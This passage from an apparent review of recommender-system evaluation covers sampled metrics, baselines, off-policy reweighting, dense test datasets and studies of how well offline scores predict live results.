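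After the split, many researchers remove test items that never appeared in the training data, since some models can't score them. For news, this may be the most damaging hidden step. It removes only a few new releases from a film dataset, but with a fixed-date split of news data it removes every article published after the cut-off, so the test measures how well the system recommends old articles.

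### Why sampled candidates mislead

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes time, so researchers often rank the one item the user chose against a small random sample of others. The original test of BERT4Rec, a widely used sequential recommender, ranked each chosen item against 100 others, with popular items more likely to be sampled. The problem with sampling is easier to see in the simpler case, where every item is equally likely to be sampled.

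Suppose a catalogue has N items, the recommender truly ranks the correct item at position r, and the researcher samples n of the other items. There are r − 1 items ranked above the correct one, so the average number of them in the sample is

n × (r − 1) / (N − 1)

If the correct item ranks 100th out of 10,000 and the sample contains 100 other items drawn at random, the sample includes on average 100 × 99 / 9,999, or about 1, of the 99 better-ranked items. The correct item therefore ranks second on average in the sampled test. It misses the top ten only if at least ten of the better-ranked items enter the sample, which happens less than once in ten million draws. The test counts this as a success, although a user shown the top ten from the full catalogue would not have seen the item. Under these conditions, ranking in the sampled top ten is roughly equivalent to ranking in the true top 900.

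Sampling the candidate items raises some systems' scores more than others'. Suppose recommender A ranks the correct article 5th for half of its readers and 3,000th for the rest, while B ranks it 100th for everyone. In the full ranking, A has a top-ten success rate of 50% and B has 0%. In the sampled test, A still has about 50%, because an article ranked 3,000th faces about 30 better-ranked competitors, but B has almost 100%. B therefore beats A in the sampled test, and repeating the test with new samples gives the same result. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) showed more generally that sampled measures do not preserve statements such as "A is better than B", even on average.

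*Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling changed the order of systems more than the other settings tested, and that larger samples agreed better with the full ranking. Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling, but they also proposed corrections for researchers who have to use it. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) developed better estimates but notes that errors can remain substantial for short lists. The example above shows why, since an item truly ranked 50th comes first in the sampled test about 61% of the time, and a first place there is therefore weak evidence of whether the item was 1st or 50th.

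Sampling can distort a value measure too. Suppose 50 of a newspaper's 1,000 current articles are about sport and a recommender fills every ten-article list with sport. A random sample of 100 articles contains about five on sport, so the recommender has to fill the remaining places with other topics and will look fairly diverse in the test, even though it shows readers only sport.

The full candidate set is a safer default, although Parajuli and colleagues point out that sampling might sometimes offset a bias already in the log. The protocol should define what the full set includes. For news, it should include every article available when the reader visits and no others, because a system that can pick last month's or next month's stories is solving a different problem. The protocol should also state whether a system may recommend items the user has already seen, which makes sense for songs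 but seldom for news.

### Baselines and tuning

A new recommender can look impressive because it is compared with weak competitors. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 recent neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven once the researchers had tuned the simple methods' settings. The seventh beat these methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

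Later work shows that neural models can be weak baselines too. In *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, Petrov and Macdonald (2022) could not reproduce the model's published results with the original code's default settings, but they succeeded after training it for up to 30 times as long. Anyone who had compared a new system with the default version had therefore used an undertrained baseline. In the 2025 tests by Gusak and colleagues, the strongest model on average was a retrained version of SASRec, a 2018 design that BERT4Rec was supposed to have surpassed.

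The results of simple methods also vary. A nearest-neighbour method was often near the bottom in the tests by Gusak and colleagues, but in Winter's tests one came first on three of five datasets at every level of filtering. A simple baseline is worth including because its result is hard to predict and it takes little computation to run.

Every system should be tuned equally, for example by trying the same number of settings on the same validation data. A test of a value also needs a baseline designed to serve that value. If a new model gives political parties more equal coverage, researchers should compare it with the existing system plus a simple step that reorders its lists to balance the parties, so they can tell whether the new model was necessary.

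### A protocol sheet for one news test

The following sheet is for an invented regional newspaper before an election on 31 May 2026. Its editors want readers to encounter the four main parties equally often.

The sheet includes an accuracy floor because a system could balance the parties perfectly with articles nobody wants to read. The floor is slightly below the current system's score, partly because readers could click only on what that system showed them. The team calculates the confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new group of readers at random from the original group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on who happened to be in the test.

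This spread is much wider for small groups. If the difference in NDCG between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.2 across readers, the 95% interval is about ±0.004 with 10,000 readers and ±0.02 with 400.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose and order ten articles each time a reader opens the app |
| Value | Equal attention to four parties, chosen by the editors on behalf of voters |
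| Value measure | For each reader, the rank-weighted share of mentions each party receives across all lists in the test period. The score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 25% each, averaged over readers; 0 is best. The team also publishes the plain shares. |
| Labels | Software counts party mentions. Two people check 500 articles by hand, and the team publishes the error rate for each party. |
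| Data | Visits, articles shown, clicks, reading time and full text, 2 March to 24 May |
| Filtering | Remove automated traffic only. Keep readers with no earlier clicks as a separate group. |
| Split | Train on 2 March to 3 May, validate on 4 to 10 May, test on 11 to 24 May. Retrain every system on data up to 10 May before the test. |
| Information at each visit | The text of available articles and the reader's clicks up to that moment |
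| Candidates | Every article from the previous 48 hours that the reader has not opened, without sampling |
| Accuracy measure | NDCG for the top ten. An article is relevant if the reader opened it during that visit and stayed for at least 30 seconds. |
| Baselines | The current system, the most-read articles, the newest articles, a random selection, a nearest-neighbour method, and the current system reordered to balance parties |
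| Tuning | 50 settings for each system that has settings to tune, then five training runs with different random starting points |
| Accuracy floor | At least 95% of the current system's NDCG overall and 90% in each activity group. The lower end of the 95% interval must clear the floor. |
| Groups | Readers with 0, 1–4, 5–19 and 20 or more clicks before the test. Results by age and region where readers have provided them. |
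| Confidence intervals | 2,000 bootstrap samples of readers, keeping each reader's visits together. Report intervals for differences between systems as well as for scores. |
| Decision | Among systems that clear every floor, choose the one with the lowest divergence. Declare a tie if the interval for the difference includes 0. |
| Publication | Code, settings, the exact split and all results, including failures |

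Suppose the current system has a divergence of 0.30 and three alternatives have lower, better scores. System A scores 0.12 but fails because it reaches only 91% of the current system's accuracy. System B scores 0.18 and reaches 98% overall, but it fails because it reaches only 84% among readers with one to four earlier clicks. The current system with reordered lists scores 0.21, reaches 97% overall and meets the accuracy floor in every group, so the team chooses it. If the team had removed everyone with fewer than five clicks, it would have chosen System B.

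## Allowing for items the user never saw

Suppose the regional newspaper's log shows no click from a reader on an article about the local hospital. She may have seen the article and not cared. The app may have placed it tenth, below where she stopped scrolling, or never shown it to her. If the log lists only clicks, there is no way to tell these cases apart from it. A new recommender that ranks the article first gets no credit in the test, even if she would have read it to the end.

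Recommenders show people things they are likely to like, and people mostly watch and rate films they expect to enjoy, so dislikes are underrepresented in the log. Statisticians call the absent reactions "missing not at random", because the chance that a reaction is missing depends on what it would have been. The logging policy, meaning the recommender running when the log was made, therefore affects both the data and the test.

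Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, measured how much hidden ratings distort a test, using a partly synthetic version of MovieLens in which they knew every user's rating of every film. They hid all but about 5% of the ratings, keeping low ratings as rare among the visible ones as they are in the real data. They then tested two deliberately faulty systems. Both predicted most ratings perfectly, but one predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first system and 0.026 for the second, but the errors measured on the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173. The system that recommended films people hated scored far better on the ordinary test because nearly all the ratings that would have revealed its mistakes were hidden.

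Some value measures don't have this problem. The newspaper can compute each party's share of a new system's lists without knowing how anyone would react to them. But accuracy, satisfaction and fairness to users all depend on reactions, so measuring them requires either a correction or better data.

### Reweighting the log

The usual correction gives more weight to reactions to items that the old system seldom showed and the new one would show often. Each record in the log is one display of an item, with a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The estimate of the new system's average reward is

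estimate = average over all records of reward × (new probability / logged probability)

The two probabilities are how likely the new system would be to show that user the item in the record, and how likely the old system was to show it. Researchers call the method inverse propensity weighting because the propensity (the logged probability) is in the denominator.

Suppose the old system showed article A 900 times, with 45 clicks, and article B 100 times, with 8 clicks. The new system would show B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time. Each click on A gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, and each click on B gets 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The weighted clicks total 5 + 72 = 77, and dividing by the 1,000 records gives an estimated click rate of 0.077 for the new system. The old system's click rate was 53 / 1,000 = 0.053, so the new one looks much better.

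However, 72 of the 77 weighted clicks come from just eight actual clicks on B. One more click on B would raise the estimate by 9 / 1,000 = 0.009, to 0.086. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.13, which includes the old system's rate. A live test of the new system would need only about 110 displays to be as precise as these 1,000 logged ones. If the old system had shown B only 1% of the time, each click on B would have a weight of 90.

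There are several ways to make the estimate steadier, each with a cost:

- Clipping sets a maximum weight. With a cap of 5, an extra click on B moves the estimate by only 0.005, but the estimate itself falls to 0.045. That is below the old system's 0.053, so the newspaper would reject the better system. As Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, puts it, clipping trades variance for bias.
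- Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If the old system had happened to show B 113 times, with 9 clicks, and A 887 times, with 44 clicks, the ordinary estimate would rise to 0.086 although the articles were no more popular. The self-normalised estimate would stay at 0.077. Schnabel and colleagues note that this version often varies less but has a small bias.
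- The direct method trains a model to predict the reward for every item, including those the old system seldom showed, and averages the predictions. The result is steady, but wrong if the model is wrong. If the model predicts a click rate of 5% for A and 6% for B, the estimate is 0.059.
- A doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and uses the reweighted records to correct it. The model expected six clicks on B and there were eight, so the correction is 2 × 9 / 1,000 = 0.018, which brings the estimate back to 0.077. With enough data, it will be close to the truth if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are right.

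### What the log has to contain

All the weighted estimates need the logged probabilities, which are best saved when the system shows the item. Someone who has only the clicks can train a model to guess the probabilities, but *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) points out that such guesses are noisy versions of the true values. In the example, guessing that the old system had a 5% chance of showing B, instead of the true 10%, would nearly double the estimate, to 0.149.

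The old system must also have had some chance of showing every item that the new one might show. Suppose the new system would show A 10% of the time, B 45% and a third article, C, the remaining 45%. If the old system never showed C, the log has no records of C to reweight. The formula still gives a click rate of 0.041, which would be correct only if nobody ever clicked on C. A system that always puts the highest-scoring item first gives every other item a zero chance of that place, so reweighting needs some deliberate randomness in what the old system shows. For news, there is the further problem that last week's log contains no reactions to this week's articles.

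Long catalogues make the weights larger. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the direct method as particularly attractive for large recommenders because inverse propensity weighting works poorly there. Another option is to group similar items and weight by the probability of showing the group, but this helps only if the items in a group are interchangeable. Lists are harder still because there are about 8 × 10²² ways to choose and order ten articles from 200, so almost no list that a new system produces will be in the log.

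Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* by assuming that a click depends on the item and its position, but not on the other items shown with it. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false. It is certainly false for some values. For example, the third article about the same party adds less to a reader's understanding than the first, however good it is.

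The way the old system randomised its choices matters as much as the amount of data it collected. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items and a new system that would choose evenly among the ten best. If the old system had picked at random from all 10,000, those ten items would appear, on average, only once in 1,000 records. That one record would have a weight of 1,000, so the estimated success rate would typically be 0% or 100%. When the old system instead picked from the ten items that a rough forecast rated highest, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of random picks from the full set.

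A company can use this shortcut if it knows roughly what it wants to test, but the publisher of a shared dataset usually can't, because other people will use the data to test systems that don't exist yet. Douglas and colleagues show that when neither the future system nor the rewards are known, choosing items uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. Random selection is expensive for a platform and can be unpleasant for its users. It would also be a poor way to test whether a system respects users' sensitivities, since it would mean showing self-harm scenes to people who had asked not to see them.

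### Datasets built for reweighting

Open Bandit comes from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese online fashion shop. For seven days in November 2019, the shop randomly assigned each display either to a system that chose items at random or to one that used Thompson sampling, which favours items that seem likely to get clicks while continuing to try others. The dataset has about 26 million records and includes the probability of each item appearing in each of three positions.

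Because both systems ran on the live site, researchers can use one system's log to estimate the other's click rate and compare the estimate with the real figure. Saito and colleagues did this for the random system, which had a click rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.50% for the Thompson system. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the full range of items.

| Method | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
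|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Direct method | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust with large weights reduced | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With 10,000 records, the error of plain reweighting was larger than the 0.15-point difference between the two systems, so the method could easily have ranked the worse system higher. With 300,000 records, the error was about a third of that difference. The direct method did not improve with more data, because its error came from a faulty model rather than too few clicks. The best method therefore depends on the size of the log, and Saito and colleagues found no reliable way to choose it automatically.

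The dataset covers only 80 items and two systems, and it has no user identifiers, so it can't be used to test how well a recommender that learns from each person's history would perform. On part of the data, Jeunen found that combining several estimators gave an interval 47% as wide as the best single estimator's. Such datasets were still scarce in 2025, according to Jeunen.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a larger alternative that includes user identifiers. For about two weeks, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a video in users' feeds with one chosen at random from a set of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. The dataset records nearly 1.2 million of these random displays and 12 kinds of reaction, including likes, "hate" and viewing time. Kuaishou kept the replacement rate secret for commercial reasons. The researchers removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten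 random videos, which left 27,285 of more than 200,000 users. Heavy users were the most likely to reach ten, so the remaining users are not a random sample even though the videos were chosen at random.

### When the reward is a survey answer

Reweighting corrects for which items people had a chance to see, but not for why they clicked, such as out of curiosity or anger.

The formula works with any reward, however, and a different one can reverse the decision. Suppose everyone in the earlier example also said whether the article was worth their time. For A, 540 of 900 people said yes, and for B, 30 of 100 did. The old system's average is 570 / 1,000 = 0.57. For the new system, the same weights as before give (540 × 0.11 + 30 × 9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.33. The new system is therefore much worse by readers' own accounts, even though it is better by clicks.

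Few people answer surveys, so a survey reward needs a second correction. TikTok asks users in their feeds whether they liked a video or thought it was appropriate for the platform. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict who would answer, largely from how often people had answered before, and weighted each answer by 1 / probability of answering. Someone with a 20% chance of answering gets a weight of 5, and someone with a 2% chance gets 50. If the second person's answer is about article B, which has an exposure weight of 9, the combined weight is 450, and that single reply can swing the result.

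The amount of data needed grows accordingly. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a newspaper that showed B in 10% of displays would need more than 10 million displays to get 100 answers about B.

Weighting also requires every survey answer to have some chance of being observed. It can't correct for videos that people swipe away before Kuaishou's question appears, or for people who never answer. It also fails if dissatisfied people stay silent for reasons the model doesn't account for. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer ratings from customer service chats and found that most people who had skipped the survey were probably dissatisfied. A dataset with survey labels should therefore record, for each display, the probability of showing the item and the probability of asking the question. It should also include the people who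 were asked but didn't reply.

### Test data with fewer gaps

Instead of correcting for missing reactions, researchers can collect them. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a table of reactions from 1,411 Kuaishou users to 3,327 videos, with 99.6% of the cells filled. The researchers first selected users and videos so that as many cells as possible were already filled. Kuaishou then inserted the remaining videos into those users' feeds over 15 days. The last 0.4% of cells are empty because some users had blocked the videos' creators.

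A second, larger table is used for training. It covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos and has data for 16.3% of the possible user-video pairs. It leaves out every pair in the dense table so that no system is trained on the test answers.

Researchers can hide some of the reactions in the dense table and see how the results change. Gao and colleagues did this with eight conversational recommenders, keeping between 10% and 90% of the data. When simulated users could like several videos, as real users do, the ranking of the systems changed with the amount of data kept, even when reactions were hidden at random. It changed more sharply when the remaining data over-represented popular or well-liked videos. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions solved only part of the problem.

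The researchers admit that the table favours popular videos, because they chose users and videos that already overlapped. They found no significant differences between these users and Kuaishou's whole audience, but the six characteristics they compared were ones such as age, location and operating system, and did not include how much people used the app. The label is also behavioural, since a video counts as liked if someone watched for more than twice its length. The researchers used watch time because actual likes were too rare.

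A complete table is impossible for films, since nobody can watch thousands of them for an experiment. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) used pooling, a method from search engine evaluation. They ran 22 recommenders for each participant and merged the top of each list into one pool. For every film in the pool, the participant saw a poster, a plot summary and details such as the cast, then reported how familiar the film was, how interested they were in watching it, and what rating they would expect to give it.

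The result is 31,236 judgements from 51 people. Each person spent nearly four hours judging films, at about 20 seconds per film. Payments to everyone who took part came to about 9,000 Canadian dollars, a small sum for data that many researchers can use.

The judgements particularly lowered the rank of the system that recommends the most popular films. It came 11th of 22 in an ordinary test on the participants' past ratings and 19th when the test used their judgements of the pool. Popular films do well in ordinary tests because more people have already seen and rated them. The top four systems kept their order, though, and the others moved by about two places on average.

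Participants were unusually active, having rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a sample of other MovieLens users, and four in five were men. The data are also much less complete than KuaiRec's, because participants judged only about 610 films each, or 2% of a catalogue of more than 31,000. A future recommender that finds an excellent film outside the pool will get no credit for it. The researchers removed films with fewer than ten ratings before creating the pool.

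Even within one set of judgements, the choice of label can change which recommender scores best. The recommender that was best at finding films people wanted to watch and had never heard of came last when the test counted all the films they wanted to watch. A service that values discovery and one that values a pleasant evening could therefore choose different recommenders using the same data.

### Comparing ordinary tests with dense ones

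Parajuli and colleagues used both datasets to compare ordinary and dense tests. They started with 45 models and variants, from simple popularity to matrix factorisation, which predicts reactions from patterns shared across users. They trained some of these several times with different rules for what counted as positive feedback, which produced 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec.

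They varied the design of the ordinary test in three ways:

- The systems ranked the full set of unseen items, a random sample of 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 in which popular items were more likely to appear.
- NDCG covered the top 10, 20 or 100 items.
- An item counted as relevant above a lower or a higher threshold, or earned credit in proportion to the rating or viewing time.

That makes 27 designs. The researchers compared each design's ranking with rankings from the dense data, where they also varied the definition of relevance and used lists of 10 and 100 items. The table gives Kendall's tau for some of the best designs. The dense test counts MovieLens films as relevant if people were very interested in watching them, and KuaiRec videos if people watched them for at least twice the video's length.

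| Candidates in the ordinary test | MovieLens, top 10 | MovieLens, top 100 | KuaiRec, top 10 | KuaiRec, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unseen items | 0.26 | 0.43 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| 1,000, favouring popular items | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

On MovieLens, the best agreement between the two tests was a tau of 0.29 for short lists and 0.43 for long ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the two tests rank 64% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The best tau for short lists fell to 0.12 when the dense test counted films as relevant if people were at least "interested" in them, rather than only if they were "very interested".

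The most accurate system on the dense MovieLens data ranked no higher than 23rd in any ordinary test, and it ranked 40th in the one whose results agreed best with the dense data. A team choosing the top system in that test would have picked the one that ranked third on the dense data, with an NDCG there of 0.24 against 0.32 for the best system.

On KuaiRec, tau was negative under every design and every definition of relevance, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the ordinary test ordered about four out of five pairs wrongly. Changing the threshold reduced the disagreement more than changing the candidates or the length of the list, but none of these changes made tau positive.

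These results also bear on the advice against sampling candidates. Krichene and Rendle judged sampled tests by whether they matched the full ranking, which assumes that the full ranking is right. Parajuli and colleagues had an independent reference, and on MovieLens the full candidate set agreed with it better than a random sample did, which supports the advice. Favouring popular items seemed to help slightly with short lists, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. It hurt with long lists.

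### How far to trust the reversal

A reversed ranking is so odd that something specific to KuaiRec probably contributed to it. Parajuli and colleagues suggest several possibilities, none of which they tested separately. They had to hide interactions at random instead of splitting by date, because the data do not preserve the order of events. They treated the fraction of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have put models designed for real ratings at a disadvantage in the ordinary test. KuaiRec also has far fewer users than MovieLens.

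The way KuaiRec separates its two tables may also affect test results. The dense table's 1,411 users make up a fifth of the users in the larger table, but the larger table records none of their interactions with the dense table's 3,327 videos. For these users, the ordinary test can therefore give credit only for videos outside the dense table, and the dense test only for videos inside it. A model that learned this artificial pattern could do well on the ordinary test and badly on the dense one.

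Parajuli and colleagues warn that pooling and the removal of rarely rated films both favour popular items, which may make the two MovieLens tests agree more than they should. But the tests also drew on different people, with MovieLens users in general for the ordinary test and 51 enthusiasts for the dense one. Smucker and Chamani had compared these groups using ordinary tests for both, and the rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.79. So some of the disagreement that Parajuli and colleagues found may come from the difference in people rather than from the missing data.

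This could help explain why Smucker and Chamani, who used the same 51 people in both tests, found their top four systems unchanged. They also compared 22 systems instead of 97 configurations and counted high ratings as relevant in both tests. Neither study supports giving up ordinary tests altogether. Together they suggest that an ordinary test can identify a group of reasonable systems for films, but that it is not a reliable way to choose the best of several systems with similar scores and may not work as well for short videos.

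Both denser references still measure preference. A person can be very interested in watching a film that leaves them miserable, and can watch a misleading video twice. Even a tau of 1 would have shown only that patchy data measure interest or viewing as well as dense data do. It would not have shown whether either kind of data tracks users' well-being or how well informed they are. The study also did not test inverse propensity weighting, so it does not show whether reweighting would have brought the rankings closer together.

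Someone could apply the pooling method to a value by changing the question. The regional newspaper might pool articles from six recommenders and have 50 readers read them and say whether each one told them something about the election that they hadn't known. Reading an article takes much longer than looking at a film poster. At three minutes each, 100 articles would take each reader five hours, and the readers would have to finish within a few days, before the news went stale. They would also judge the articles one at a time, so their answers could not show whether a whole list had covered the election fairly.

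## Checking whether offline scores predict live results

Once the regional newspaper has followed its protocol and allowed for articles its readers never saw, it can identify the recommender that scores best on stored data. Its readers may still respond in ways the stored data did not predict. The newspaper can test this directly by running several recommenders live and checking whether the live results rank them in the same order as their offline scores. A few researchers have done this, and their results range from good agreement to worse than guessing.

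### The case for and against static data

A fixed dataset lets a team test far more ideas than it could show to users. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2018) scored 800 variants of a Czech travel agency's recommender offline, but the agency had only enough visitors to try 12 of them live. Testing a terrible variant offline takes some computing time, but nobody has to use it. A live test can't be repeated exactly, because the catalogue and the audience will have changed, but anyone who has the data can repeat an offline calculation years later. That includes critics whom the company would never allow to experiment on its site, and they can also score the same recommendations against a value the company never considered.

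One argument against static data is that a log records how people reacted to an earlier system on an earlier screen. The travel agency usually placed its recommendations where visitors had to scroll down to see them. It recorded 2,102 visits to tours it had recommended, but only 928 clicks on the recommendations. Many visitors presumably found the tours by searching or browsing. The offline score is the same whether a recommendation appears at the top or the bottom of the page.

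Recommendations also change the people who receive them, and the changes build up. A reader who gets ten stories about the same murder may open all ten in the first week, tire of the subject in the second week and cancel her subscription in the third month. An offline test that hides a few of her first-week clicks and checks whether a system predicts them will give a high score to the system that sent her the stories.

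### The RecoGym argument

Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021 that static datasets were inadequate for learning values. They cited one source, *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018), for the declining reputation of offline benchmarks. Most of the *RecoGym* team worked at the advertising company Criteo, and their argument is about adverts for products.

What people do while browsing a shop, called organic behaviour, is different from how they react to a recommendation. The usual offline test checks only how well a system predicts the browsing, but an advertiser needs to know which advert would bring the shopper back. Someone who has spent an hour comparing tents may ignore another advert for a tent and click on one for a stove.

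In the paper's model, the chance of a click on a recommended product is

click rate = f(browsing interest + difference)

where f is a function that rises with its input, and "difference" stands for everything that makes a reaction to an advert depart from browsing behaviour. It averages zero across products. If it is zero for every product, the products people browse most are also the best ones to recommend, and an ordinary offline test will favour the right system. Suppose instead that a shopper's browsing interest is 2 for tents and 1 for stoves, and the difference is −0.5 for tents and +1 for stoves. The totals are 1.5 and 2, so the stove is the better advert although the browsing log puts tents first.

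Reweighting logged data helps only when the new recommender resembles the one that produced the log. Rohde and colleagues therefore built a simulator where a recommender can show any product to an artificial shopper and receive immediate feedback on whether the shopper clicks.

The paper is weak evidence that offline tests fail. Rohde and colleagues state that practitioners increasingly report a poor match between offline and live results, but they do not measure the match, and their graphs only sketch what they expect. Their remedy, RecoGym, is a public simulator that gives every researcher the same task and the same artificial shoppers. That makes it a standard test itself, which complicates Stray and colleagues' use of the paper. It also replaces one problem with another, since somebody must then show that the artificial shoppers behave like real ones.

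### Early comparisons

In 2014 Florent Garcin and colleagues compared several recommenders offline and live on the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch. According to Peska, the results differed enough to change which methods came out best. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) reports that Garcin's team favoured the explanation that offline tests overrate systems that recommend popular articles. A random selection did much better with real readers than its offline score suggested, perhaps because it let them discover things. In a follow-up, Garcin's group tried to predict live performance from five offline measures and found no formula that worked everywhere.

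Peska and Vojtas chose their 12 live variants to include the best and worst performers on each kind of offline measure. The test ran for a month with 4,287 users. Variants with the same offline accuracy could perform very differently live. Two of them ranked tours by how similar their features were to those of tours the visitor had viewed, and both had an offline NDCG of 0.21 for the top 100. Yet among people who had viewed up to five tours, one had the highest click rate of the 12, at 1.12%, and the other had the lowest, at 0.56%. The two variants used the visitor's history in slightly different ways, but Peska and Vojtas suspect the gap arose mainly because the worse variant hardly ever repeated tours the visitor had already seen, which people choosing a holiday may want to see again.

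The other ten variants had click rates between 0.63% and 0.95%. Each variant made about 10,900 recommendations, so a click rate of 0.7% has a 95% interval of at least ±0.16 percentage points. Much of the ranking among those ten could be due to chance.

The relationship between offline and live results also depended on how many tours a visitor had viewed. For people who had viewed only one or two, variants with better offline accuracy tended to do better live. For people who had viewed 16 or more, the correlation was negative, and variants that recommended unfamiliar tours did better. An average over all visitors would have hidden this reversal. Peska and Vojtas suggest that experienced visitors had already seen the obvious choices.

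They then trained a model to predict live results from the offline measures, excluding the most experienced visitors because they found no reliable pattern for that group. Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual rankings was about 0.4. In a second live test, the variants that the model predicted would do well had a click rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the best variant from the first test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

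Kasalický and colleagues tested how often the model with the best offline score also gets the most clicks. They ran five models on each of five live services: an alcohol shop, a pet supply shop, a fashion shop, a wholesaler of African goods, and a video streaming service. Their offline measure was recall, the share of hidden items that a model places among its top recommendations, with two changes. The model had to predict each interaction using only that user's earlier activity, and a correct prediction counted more if the item was less popular. At the setting that worked best, an item a hundredth as popular as another counted about four times as much.

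Ordinary recall picked the live winner 12.86% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing among five models. The best altered version picked the winner only 34.29% of the time. These figures rest on little evidence. They match 9 and 24 successes out of 70 combinations of service and list length, but there were only five live winners to predict. The researchers also chose the best of 42 versions after seeing the live results, so it would probably do less well on a sixth service.

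### Eleven recommenders with simulated users

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) simulated the users, which let them separate the causes of disagreement between offline and online results. They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In the one they studied most closely, 1,000 users rate 1,700 items from 1 to 5 according to how much they like each item's topic. Each recommendation raises a user's liking for the item's topic by a fixed amount and lowers their liking for all other topics by the same amount in total. Users also get bored and give lower ratings if one topic comes up too often.

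The researchers trained each recommender on 100,000 ratings and calculated its offline scores. They then let it make recommendations and learn from the responses until it had 200,000 ratings in all. In all six environments, recommenders with higher offline NDCG generally earned higher average ratings, but beyond a certain point, further gains in NDCG made little difference to the ratings.

A simple recommender that gives everyone the items with the highest average ratings scored about the same offline as random selection. As the simulation ran, its ratings climbed well above those for random selection because it had shifted users' tastes towards particular topics. Average liking for each topic began at about 3, and by the end it was above 4.5 for two of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with users whose tastes could not change, the recommender did no better than random selection.

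This result is a problem for live tests as well as offline ones. A company watching real users would have seen ratings rise and counted that as a success, although the recommender raised them by changing what people liked. Some would call this broadening a person's tastes and others manipulation, but the average rating is the same either way.

Krauth and colleagues drew their offline ratings at random from all users and items, so no earlier recommender had shaped the data. Real logs are rarely so favourable. The researchers advise treating failure in a simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, and success as much weaker evidence for it.

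### The OTTO experiment

Running many separate recommenders live is expensive because engineers have to train and maintain each one. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found a way to test several with a single model on OTTO, a large German online shop. The method has five steps:

1. Train one model on two tasks. At OTTO these were predicting which product a shopper will click next and predicting whether the shopper will order it. During training, the software repeatedly draws a random pair of weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. It gives the weights to the model as an input and also uses them to decide how much errors on each task count. Afterwards, engineers can enter any pair of weights and get a recommender with that balance.
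2. Choose several pairs of weights, and calculate the offline measures for each on later data that the model has not seen.
3. Divide live visitors at random into one group for each pair.
4. Serve each group with its own setting and record the outcomes.
5. Use regression to test whether each offline measure predicts each live outcome.

A system with only one task can still use the method. Wilm and Normann suggest adding an artificial second task that pushes the model towards scoring all items equally. This produces a range of recommenders, from ones that strongly favour some items to ones that score all items about the same.

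The study used three offline measures. Recall is the share of all test clicks for which the clicked product was in the model's top 20. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. The third measure is the product of the two, which is the share of all test clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order. Suppose there are 1,000 test clicks. Setting A predicts 400 of them, of which 40 led to orders, so its recall is 40%, its order density is 10% and the product is 4%. Setting B predicts 450, of which 42 led to orders, so its recall is 45%, its order density is 9.3% and the product is 4.2%. Based on these scores, B should attract more clicks than A, turn a smaller share of them into orders, and still produce slightly more orders.

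The live test ran for two weeks in 2024 with five groups and about 26.5 million displays. Each estimate below is roughly the percentage change in the outcome when the offline measure rises by 1%.

| Offline measure | Live outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click rate | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | 1.26 | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
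| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

In one test, higher recall predicted more clicks but fewer orders per click, so whether recall predicts live success depends on the measure of success.

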